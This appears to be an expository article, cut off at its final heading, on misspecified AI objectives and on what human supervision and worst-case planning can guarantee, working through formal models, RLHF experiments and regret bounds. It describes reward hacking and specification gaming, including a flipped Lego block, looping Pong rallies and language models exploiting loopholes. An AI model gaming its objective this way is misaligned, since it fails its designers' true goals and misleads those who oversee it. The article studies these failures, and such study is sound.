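# Human supervision and worst-case planning as remedies for misspecified AI objectives: what each can and cannot guarantee

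## What objective misspecification is, and what a guarantee against it must say

A machine learning system optimises an objective, usually a formula that scores its behaviour. Its designers write that formula, or train a second system to produce the scores, as a stand-in for what they want. This stand-in is the proxy objective. The true objective is what the designers or users want, including everything they never wrote down. Objective misspecification is a design fault in which the two differ in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. Researchers propose two broad remedies. In human supervision, people judge, correct and if necessary stop the system while it learns and works. In worst-case planning, the system chooses behaviour whose result stays acceptable even if the objective is wrong in the worst plausible way. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for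 policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, presents the two together.

### Training by an objective

A machine learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Training changes those numbers a little at a time to improve a score. Rudner and Toner begin with the example of the CAPTCHA, a web puzzle in which users pick the picture tiles that contain a traffic light. A model trained to solve these puzzles is scored by its error rate on old ones, which training lowers. When engineers want a system to act, they usually use reinforcement learning, in which training raises a score called a reward. In both cases, anything the designers wanted but left out of the score has no effect on training.

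Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions or outputs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a standard formal version, in which a policy takes the history so far (the states the system has passed through and the actions it took) and assigns a probability to each possible next action. For a chatbot, the history is the conversation and the next action is the next piece of text. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards along the path it produces, with later rewards counted for less, averaged over chance. J(π) is the score of policy π under the true objective, and Ĵ(π) is its score under the proxy. Training searches for the policy with the highest Ĵ, but J measures how well that policy actually performs. The regret is J of the best possible policy minus J of the policy training found. Some differences between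 the proxy and the true objective cause no regret. For example, a proxy that doubles every reward still ranks all policies correctly.

Some tasks, such as writing a good summary or doing a convincing backflip, have no known formula for success. Designers can instead train a reward model, which learns from people's judgements (for example, which of two clips looks more like a backflip) to predict how people would rate a behaviour. The main system then trains on those predictions. The objective can still be misspecified, because a reward model is itself a proxy with its own errors, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a familiar example, in which language models write at length because the reward model associates length with quality.

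### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner separate three things that the word "specification" can mean, with a robot that moves a mug as their example.

The ideal specification, or true objective, is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants. For a robot that moves a mug, this is to take the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification, or proxy, is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards the robot for keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does once people use it.

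The formula replaces the wish to "break nothing" with "keep your distance", which is easier to compute but means something else. It also leaves out the mug's own safety, so there is no penalty for delivering it cracked, as long as it arrives on time and in the right place.

Ortega and Maini of DeepMind set out this scheme before the brief did, in a 2018 post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*. The brief does not cite the post, though its acknowledgements thank Maini. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, credit the post for their definition of misspecification as the gap between the ideal and the design specification. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also follow it, and describe the levels as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. The accounts agree on wishes and blueprint but differ slightly on behaviour. For Rudner and Toner,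 the revealed specification is the observed behaviour itself, whereas for Shah and colleagues it is the objective that best describes that behaviour, and they add that several objectives may describe it equally well. Even careful observation of a system may therefore not reveal which objective it is following.

A second kind of failure can occur even when the reward formula is correct. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it gained reward for apples, lost reward to monsters, and could collect shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it kept favouring shields over apples even after it had destroyed the monsters, although the reward was correct throughout. Agents trained on longer episodes did not have the problem. The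 cause was a distribution shift, a change between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets, and a guarantee about the formula alone would not have prevented this failure.

### Side effects and reward hacking

A formula can misstate an objective by omitting something that matters or by measuring something incorrectly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates omission with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The formula mentions only the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker. This is called a negative side effect, because the robot does the task but damages something the objective left out. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the formula would still omit electrical sockets, walls and anything else nobody thought to list.

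In reward hacking, the system scores well without doing the task in any sense the designer would accept. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from a robotics experiment. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks. A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

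*AI Finds A Way* (2026) further divides such cases into flawed scoring rules and flawed training environments, where the rule may be reasonable but a bug lets the agent bypass the challenge. The boundary is fuzzy because the rule and the environment together specify the task. Language models also exploit such flaws. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The test covered one family of models under one protocol, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general trend from it.

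There is still reason to expect the problem to grow. Krakovna and colleagues observe that, given a slightly wrong objective, a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. A proxy that worked well for years can therefore fail because the optimiser improved, even if nobody changed the proxy.

### What the 2021 brief asked for

Rudner and Toner reviewed three ways to convey a richer objective: learning from demonstrations, learning from human feedback, and inverse reward design, in which the system treats its written reward as evidence of what is good rather than as a definition of it. They found these methods hard to implement or too costly for many uses. Even human feedback and inverse reward design did not guarantee that specification problems would be avoided, and no widely applicable test or theory could ensure that a system's behaviour would match the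 ideal specification. They concluded that research should take worst cases into account and produce algorithms that either build in human supervision more explicitly or offer theoretical guarantees for worst-case performance "under a given specification". They expected machine learning to suit only narrow, tightly prescribed settings until there was significant progress.

Developers have deployed general-purpose language models in many settings that nobody tightly prescribed, without waiting for these problems to be solved. The research agenda has changed less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still calls for research on capturing intent in a specification, building systems guaranteed to meet it, and verifying with high confidence that they do. A list of priorities does not prove that every part of the problem is unsolved, but it shows that its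 compilers considered the work unfinished.

The brief's "either/or" also needs some care, because human supervision is a procedure and a guarantee is a statement. We can prove things about a supervised system, and planning for the worst case does not by itself prove anything, so we have to examine both remedies in the same way.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee against misspecification is a conditional statement of this general form: if assumptions A hold, then in every situation from a set S, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result, measured by the true objective, is no worse than a bound B. For the mug robot, the guarantee might be that if the camera locates objects to within a centimetre, then in any kitchen with level surfaces, at least 999 moves out of 1,000 end with nothing broken.

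The bound needs a reference point. Theorists often bound regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. Marklund and colleagues object that a system can fall well short of the best possible and still do good, so a bound on regret does not distinguish mediocre help from harm. The worst achievable result is also a poor fit, because it describes a capable agent trying to do damage, while the usual worry is damage as a by-product. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing with the baseline value, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. A system that does worse than baseline does harm, but that harm could be as minor as a robot breaking a vase, which nobody would call a catastrophe. They therefore add a lower reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, roughly a world with the benefits of past human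 effort undone. The further a system moves the outcome from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, the worse the catastrophe.

Even "do nothing" can be an unreliable baseline. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping is not a passive action. They suggest comparing with a reference policy, which is a policy already known to be safe, even if it is not very good.

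A probabilistic guarantee must also specify what the probability is over, which could be the training data the system happened to get, the situations it meets in use, or what its designers might turn out to want. Marklund and colleagues average over the last of these, among other things, and state explicitly that their measure of performance describes the design process, not the particular policy it produces. A good average can still include a rare disaster, and a bound that holds with probability 99.9% doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the remaining 0.1% of cases.

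Four questions get at most of this, and one can put them to any guarantee.

1. Which failures does it cover? A proof that the mug robot never touches another object deals with collisions and leaves out the dropped mug.
2. In which situations does it hold? The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* learns its strategies in an office, and they may be dangerous on a factory floor. The strength of the optimiser belongs here as well, for the reason that Krakovna and colleagues give.
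3. Under which assumptions? Typical ones are that people's judgements are right on average, or that the true objective is somewhere among the candidates the system considers.
4. Can anyone check those assumptions? In a toy world, yes. At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built test environments with a performance function that the agent never sees, so the researchers could compare the reward it collected with the behaviour they intended. Outside the laboratory there is no such function to consult.

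An otherwise impressive theorem is most likely to fail on the fourth question, because a proof can be flawless even when nobody can confirm its assumptions. The assurance gap is the difference between what someone has proved or tested and what a user needs to know before relying on the system.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" can refer to the objective, to the input or to the behaviour, and protection against one is no protection against the others.

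In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it two of her past choices. Both times she took the only flight without a stop. Her true weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight, but the weights +1, −5 and +2 also fit both choices. An assistant that adopts these learned weights as its proxy objective books Alice expensive night flights, and in the test case it picks the worst flight on the list. Worst-case planning considers every set of weights that fits the evidence, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the policy whose lowest score across that set is highest. Formally, it chooses the policy π that maximises the minimum of J_r(π) over all objectives r in the set, where J_r(π) is the score π would get if r were the true objective.

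The worst input is the worst situation an assistant could face while its objective stays fixed. It could be a misprinted fare, or a ticket site built to fool booking software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for methods to find specification flaws that appear only in unusual or adversarial conditions. An assistant could withstand all such inputs and still pursue an objective with the wrong weights.

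To find the worst behaviour consistent with the instructions, we ask how badly a system could act without breaking them. The Lego flip is one example. Another is responding to a request for "the cheapest non-stop flight to London" by sending Alice to London, Ontario. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every policy that complies with the instructions, including perverse ones, because nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce.

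The brief's phrase "under a given specification" causes trouble here, because it most naturally means that the specification is fixed while the input or the behaviour varies. A guarantee of that sort is useful against hostile inputs and software faults. But if the specification itself is wrong, the system can fully satisfy the guarantee and the mug can still break.

### Why nuanced goals are the hard case

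A nuanced goal has aspects that matter but that nobody has fully stated or can directly measure. Much of machine learning's success came from avoiding such goals. Rudner and Toner note that the field made its greatest progress on tasks with good-enough proxies, such as the number of misclassified pictures. Hiring strong candidates is a nuanced goal with no such count. Amazon trained a tool to rate résumés highly when they resembled those of people the company had already hired. The tool learned the gender disparity in that record and marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Engineers took several months to discover the problem. A slightly unfair ranking can look like ordinary good work, so it is harder to notice than a flipped Lego block, which is obvious within a minute.

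Objectives are hard to specify completely, partly because of the expense. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward design to writing legal contracts, which leave out contingencies because thinking of them and drafting clauses for them is expensive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours, so people must accept less than a complete guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) grades safety specifications on a scale from none at all to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. Narrower specifications are routine for automated controllers, but a fully nuanced goal would require one at the top of the scale.

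More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether a true objective exists to be written down. Marklund and colleagues assume that a person could specify their own preferences given enough time, so the only obstacle is effort. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that even a single individual rarely has a coherent utility function, meaning one consistent scoring of all outcomes. Kenton and colleagues add that somebody must first decide whose wishes count, and whether "what they want" means their instructions, their choices, their informed preferences or their wellbeing. If the sceptics are right, J in the statement of a guarantee has no settled value for some of the outcomes people care about most, so a bound on J has no definite meaning for those outcomes.

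Both remedies may miss an aspect of the goal that nobody has stated and nobody can measure. A supervisor can correct only what they notice and recognise as wrong, and a worst-case planner accounts only for the objectives that a person or learning method put into its uncertainty set.

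## Both remedies compared in one mathematical model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) use a simple mathematical model in which a person can act only through a robot (their word for any AI system) and cannot tell it everything that matters. They prove how bad the outcome can be when the robot pursues a fixed proxy objective, then work out what the person can guarantee by planning for the worst case, updating the proxy as the robot works, or limiting what the robot may change. Because all the results come from the same model, we can see which assumptions each guarantee depends on.

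### A proxy that leaves things out

A state of this world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each giving the amount of one attribute that the person values. The true objective is a continuous utility function U(s) that rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint function C(s) measures the resources a state requires, and because resources are scarce, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once it reaches zero, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

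The person gives the robot a proxy utility function Ũ that depends on only m of the L attributes (m < L). The robot moves through possible states so that Ũ approaches its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how it moves.

In the example, the robot ranks posts or videos for users. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

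Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the result without giving a start point or floors, so the values used here are only illustrative. Every floor is zero, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with the attributes in the order above. This fits their description of a chronological or random feed, which begins with high diversity and well-being. The squares sum to 100, so the feed already uses its whole budget. The robot raises revenue and engagement quality equally, and to stay within the budget it lowers diversity and well-being equally.

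| State | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The highest possible utility in this world is 20. The proxy and utility rise together until that point, so anyone comparing them before then would see no divergence. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy but lowers utility by 1.86, leaving the person worse off than at the start. With floors at zero, the loss is bounded.

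Changing the proxy's mix of revenue and engagement quality would not help. By Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could raise its proxy score by lowering that attribute further and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. Optimizing any proxy built from revenue and engagement quality alone therefore ends with no diversity and no well-being, and no such state is worth more than 14.14.

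### When the damage has no limit

Theorem 2 identifies the worlds in which an incomplete proxy can end arbitrarily badly. For any utility level u, take the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The theorem's condition is that this set is compact for every u, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute has the following property. For every level u and every omitted attribute k, with the other floors held fixed, there is a number B such that fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below u whenever the floor b_k is below B.

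The proof that compactness leads to this outcome starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. If the floor is low enough to allow lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly, the freed resources can raise a mentioned one, producing a new state with a higher proxy score. The new state must be worth less than u, because the first had the highest score of all states worth at least u. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore ends up in a state worth less than u.

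Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the condition to hold when people value each further unit of an attribute less, or when each further unit costs more. The recommender example also meets the condition, but it violates the model's assumption that cost rises with every attribute. Its cost is a sum of squares, which grows again as an attribute drops below zero, so every attribute must stay between −10 and 10. Utility therefore cannot fall without limit, wherever the floors are set.

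*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a world of two attributes, x and y. Utility is x + y, but the robot maximizes only the proxy x, subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y cannot fall below 0, the robot ends near (4.25, 0), with utility 4.25. With a floor of −10, utility drops to about −5.7, and with a floor of −100, to about −95.7. The robot lowers y as far as it can even though this barely raises x, which never exceeds 4.33.

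Neth has two objections to reading the theorem as a general account of how proxies fail. The first is that the theorem doesn't establish that the actual floors are low enough. In his example, with a floor of zero, the robot does harm if it starts from (3, 3), worth 6, but leaves the person slightly better off if it starts from (2, 2), worth 4. The second is that compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail under those functions too. If we map x + y into the range from 0 to 1 while preserving the ranking of states, the robot ends in the same poor state, but the theorem no longer applies.

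His replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned attribute start above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the start. Combined with Theorem 1, this guarantees an eventual loss. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), as it should. But a loss can also occur when the condition fails. The recommender's start fails it because a feed with no well-being and 5.77 of everything else would be worth 17.3, which is no worse than the start, but the robot still causes a loss, ending at 14.1.

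A complete list of attributes would not remove the problem either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the model to proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but some proxies of this kind are highest where the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Their theorem applies to any world with a bounded set of possible states. It uses the frontier, which is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some proxy that includes every attribute is certain to lead to utility at or below a given level exactly when a state on the frontier has utility that low. In the recommender, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and worth only 10, so a proxy that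 includes all four attributes can do worse than the one that includes two. The paper proves only that such proxies exist and leaves open how likely training is to produce one.

### Planning for the worst robot

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the person intervene. At regular intervals, the person sees every state so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the robot off. A cautious person wants the plan with the best worst-case result.

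That plan is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3). The person knows only that the robot increases the proxy, so it could raise a mentioned attribute at a tiny rate ε while cutting an unmentioned one at the enormous rate 1/ε. In the recommender, diversity could collapse from 7 to 0 while revenue barely rose, and the robot would still be increasing the proxy. However soon the person next checks, the damage may already be done. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an early supplement to the paper, concludes that the person can hope for a benefit but cannot ensure one.

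This worst case is taken over the robot's possible behaviours, with the proxy fixed. Worst-case planning over an uncertainty set of objectives is a different calculation and need not give zero. Suppose a planner controls the recommender directly and knows that all four attributes matter, but only that each weight lies between ½ and 2. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the plan with the best worst case is a small move to about (1.7, 1.7, 6.9, 6.9). The gain is at least about 0.15 for any weights in that range, and about 1.15 if all the weights are 1.

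If the weights could be any numbers from zero upwards, the guaranteed gain is again zero. The feed has no spare resources, so every change lowers some attribute, and that attribute might be the only one with a positive weight. In this example, the gain lost to worst-case planning depends on how much is already known about the weights.

### Updating the proxy

To get more than zero from intervention, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient. An efficient robot may sacrifice diversity to gain revenue, but it doesn't destroy diversity when that gains nothing. Formally, it never goes to a state if another possible state scores at least as well on the proxy, moves no attribute further from its present value, and moves at least one less.

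The person then needs to know which attributes to put in the proxy. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute in the present state. In the recommender, a small increase in any attribute adds the same amount to utility, but it costs more the more of that attribute there already is. The sensitivity works out as 1/(2sᵢ). At (1, 1, 7, 7) it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Moving a small unit of the budget from diversity to revenue gains about 0.5 and costs about 0.07, so the designers' proxy is a good one at the start. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the figures have swapped, and the same proxy is the worst available pair.

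Theorem 3 turns this into a guarantee. The person chooses the m attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities and sets the proxy equal to the true utility function with all other attributes frozen at their present values. Within some region around the present state, any state that an efficient robot can reach and that has a higher proxy value than the present one then also has higher true utility.

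The guarantee is only local. An efficient robot might raise only revenue and lower only diversity to do it. Utility climbs to 18 at (5, 1, 5, 7), falls back to 16 at (7, 1, 1, 7), and then drops below its starting value. The person has to update the proxy before that happens, which is why Proposition 4 limits the robot's speed. If the robot moves at a rate below ε and the person checks at intervals of δ, it moves less than εδ between checks. As long as every state within that distance is inside the safe region, utility improves over each interval.

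The improvements can stop before utility reaches its maximum. Theorem 3 requires a strict gap between the m highest sensitivities and the rest, so its guarantee no longer holds when the top m + 1 are equal. Along the equal path in the table, this happens at the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), where every sensitivity is 0.1. But at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), where utility is 17.5, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. A proxy limited to two attributes then has no guaranteed improvement, although utility could still rise by 2.5.

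Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. By Proposition 2, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. This prevents the loss but doesn't guarantee any benefit. In the recommender example, if diversity and well-being stay at 7, no resources are left to increase revenue or engagement quality, so the robot can do nothing useful.

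Proposition 5 combines freezing with updating. At each check the person chooses the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot trades one for the other while the others stay fixed. Under the model's assumptions this converges to the best possible state. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the person can begin with revenue and diversity (ties don't matter), and the robot moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. Engagement quality is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, and trading those two brings the feed to (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. Two proxies are enough if the robot has time to finish each trade. The same rule also gets the feed moving again from (3, 3, 3, 8.54).

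### What the guarantees assume

All the results on intervention keep the compactness condition and assume that utility and cost are smooth, that utility is concave (further gains are never worth more than earlier ones), and that cost is convex (further gains never cost less than earlier ones). The other assumptions vary from result to result.

| What the person does | What the person gets | What must also hold |
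|---|---|---|
| Switches off at once (Proposition 3) | No loss and no gain | The off switch works |
| Has the robot leave unmentioned attributes alone (Proposition 2) | No loss, but perhaps no gain | The robot can hold every unmentioned attribute still, and the proxy is right about the others |
| Updates the proxy (Theorem 3, Proposition 4) | Improvement until too many sensitivities tie | The robot is efficient and slow enough. The person sees every attribute, knows which matter most now and can always intervene |
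| Updates the proxy and has the robot leave the rest alone (Proposition 5) | The best possible state | The robot meets the conditions in both rows above. The person also knows which attribute matters least now |

The people in the first and third rows have the same powers: they can observe the robot, change its proxy and switch it off. Supervision alone guarantees no more than caution does. The extra gain comes from the robot's good behaviour and what the person knows.

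NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its four reviews. One reviewer points out that working out sensitivities requires the true utility function, and anyone who had that function could just give it to the robot. The reviewer adds that much of the difficulty of specifying objectives is that people don't know which attributes they care about most.

This objection is strong but perhaps slightly overstated. To rank sensitivities in the present state, a person needs to know only what is currently worth more per unit of resources. An editor can see that a feed has become monotonous without being able to write a formula for a good one. Whether supervisors see such things reliably is an empirical question.

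Neth's version of the complaint is harder to answer. Different attributes enter the proxy at different times, so the person must eventually be able to measure all of them. In the two-step run to (5, 5, 5, 5), the second proxy includes well-being, which the designers originally left out because they could hardly measure it.

The same reviewer doubts that leaving unmentioned attributes unchanged is desirable. If a tree is growing and the proxy doesn't mention its height, a robot that must keep the height constant has to keep cutting the tree. The rule makes sense only where the robot is the sole cause of change. The reviewer said that the reply from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had not really addressed these comments. The reviewer also observed that the paper shows interaction is sufficient for a good result in this model, but not that it is necessary. The published abstract claims only that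 some interactivity is "desirable".

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. The person needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Along the equal path in the recommender, this rule would halt the robot just past 20. With this weaker assumption, improvement is no longer guaranteed, since utility may fall from the first moment. Even the direction of change can be hard to judge, because harm may appear late or have some other cause.

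In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say it is unclear whether catastrophes like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are easy to avoid. Using their own model, they argue that a system with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes must have limited capabilities to be safe, and that the right limit also makes it useful. A recommender too weak to get past (5, 5, 5, 5) would be a small example, but choosing that limit in advance takes much the same knowledge as choosing when to stop.

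The other reviewers questioned the model itself. One thought the results depended heavily, though not obviously, on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better. The same reviewer restated the theorems as fairly simple intuitions and found the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. Another noted that realistic problems have millions of states, so nobody could specify the model for them. The fourth objected that the model presupposes an AI with general abilities, whereas engineers build systems for narrow tasks and test the objective for each. General-purpose language models have since weakened that objection. In a summary that NeurIPS also published, the area chair acknowledged the doubts about real-world use and recommended the paper for formalising "accepted lore".

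The fourth reviewer also doubted whether a fixed list of numbers that yields a single score can represent human preferences at all, and this doubt has held up better than the first. Neth's Actual Balance condition partly answers it for the negative result. To conclude that a fixed proxy will end in a loss, we only need the person to rank the starting state above every state in which some neglected attribute has hit its floor, and their ranking of other states can have gaps. The guarantees for updating require much more, because the person must compare small changes in all the attributes at every check.

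## The case for continuing human supervision

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person improves the recommender by judging, at every check, what the feed has too little of. Supporters of human supervision think people are fairly good at such judgements and bad at listing in advance everything they want. Very few of the diners who can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one could define a good one in terms of a robot's sensor readings. On this view, designers should spend less effort perfecting the objective beforehand and correct its errors as they appear.

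In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) sought a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human body. Having a person score every action is impractical because training can take thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore asked people for a small number of judgements and trained a reward model to generalise from them. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences*, presents it as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions.

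### Learning from comparisons

The method runs three processes at the same time.

1. The system acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they cannot compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices so far, and the policy then trains on the new predictions.

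To fit a reward model to choices, one needs a formula that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

With rewards of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the result depends only on the difference between the rewards.

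The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. If the first clip's predicted reward is 1 higher than the second's, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks the first clip and 1.31 when they pick the second. Training changes the predicted rewards to lower the total penalty. A gap of 1 fits best if people pick the first clip in 73 of 100 such comparisons, and a gap of about 2.2 fits best if they pick it in 90. The method thus estimates how much better one behaviour is from how consistently people choose it.

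People also make careless mistakes when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps predicted probabilities at 95%. They also train several reward models on different samples of the choices and ask people about the pairs on which these models disagree most, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

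### What people taught with a few hundred comparisons

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure performance. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to do nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system matched training on the true reward in some of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

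The backflip had no reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it, so the experiment shows how quickly people can teach a behaviour when they know exactly what they are looking for. It is weaker evidence about nuanced goals, because a clip of a second or two shows nearly everything that matters about a backflip.

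For the case for *continuing* supervision, a less famous experiment is more useful. Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training and then let the system optimise the resulting reward model. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played endless repeating rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because it had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained agent and then had to judge very different play. When people kept comparing new clips, they could correct such errors. (Whether a reward model can stay accurate under much heavier optimisation is a separate question.)

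### What regret bounds prove

Theorists study the same loop as a series of rounds in which the system chooses a policy, receives one or more comparisons and updates. Cumulative regret is the sum of the regret from every round. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero.

Asking for feedback along the way does not ensure this. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) give an example with three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, favours answers whose value relative to the good one is still uncertain, and draws both answers for its next comparison from that same policy. It can keep comparing the two worthless answers with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. With a probability of at least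 16%, its value stays at least 0.5 below that of the best policy for an exponentially long time. If the largest possible reward is 1 and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a weight of 0.02, a typical value for language models, this can last more than 10²¹ rounds.

Li and Yan's own algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that its cumulative regret over T rounds is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the weight of that penalty. For small β this is close to √T. The proof assumes that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and it covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, which is much simpler than a conversation.

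Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let the judges be wrong. Each of M sources (a person, an expert or another model) compares the system's behaviour with that of a reference policy in each of K rounds. A source's deviation in a round is the gap between its probability of preferring the new behaviour and the probability for an ideal judge. The number ω is an upper limit on each source's total deviation over all K rounds. Apart from logarithms and factors for the complexity of the problem, they prove that regret is at most of order

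√(K/M) + ω.

If the system must also learn how its environment works, the bound has another term that grows as √K, and adding judges does not reduce that term.

Suppose four sources judge 10,000 rounds, and each is biased by one percentage point in the wrong direction every round. The first term, which reflects random mistakes, is 50, and ω, which reflects the accumulated bias, is 100. With 100 sources, the first term falls to 10 but ω stays at 100. With four sources and a million rounds, the terms are 500 and 10,000. Adding sources averages out random mistakes but not a constant bias, so the average regret per round may never approach zero.

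No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Shi and colleagues prove it by considering two behaviours, one slightly better than the other, and judges who choose between them by coin flip. If the difference is small enough, the coin flips stay within the limit ω, and the answers contain no information about which behaviour is better. An algorithm that ignores the possibility of bias can do much worse, with regret of order ω√K. In the example with 10,000 rounds, that is 10,000, the highest regret possible. Shi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this larger regret by giving less weight to comparisons on which the plausible reward models disagree most.

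To run the procedure, designers need an upper limit on ω. The proof no longer applies if this limit is too low, and designers cannot measure ω without access to the ideal judge. The theorem also assumes one ideal judge for everyone, so when two annotators reasonably want different things, at least one of them counts as mistaken.

### Repairing a written objective

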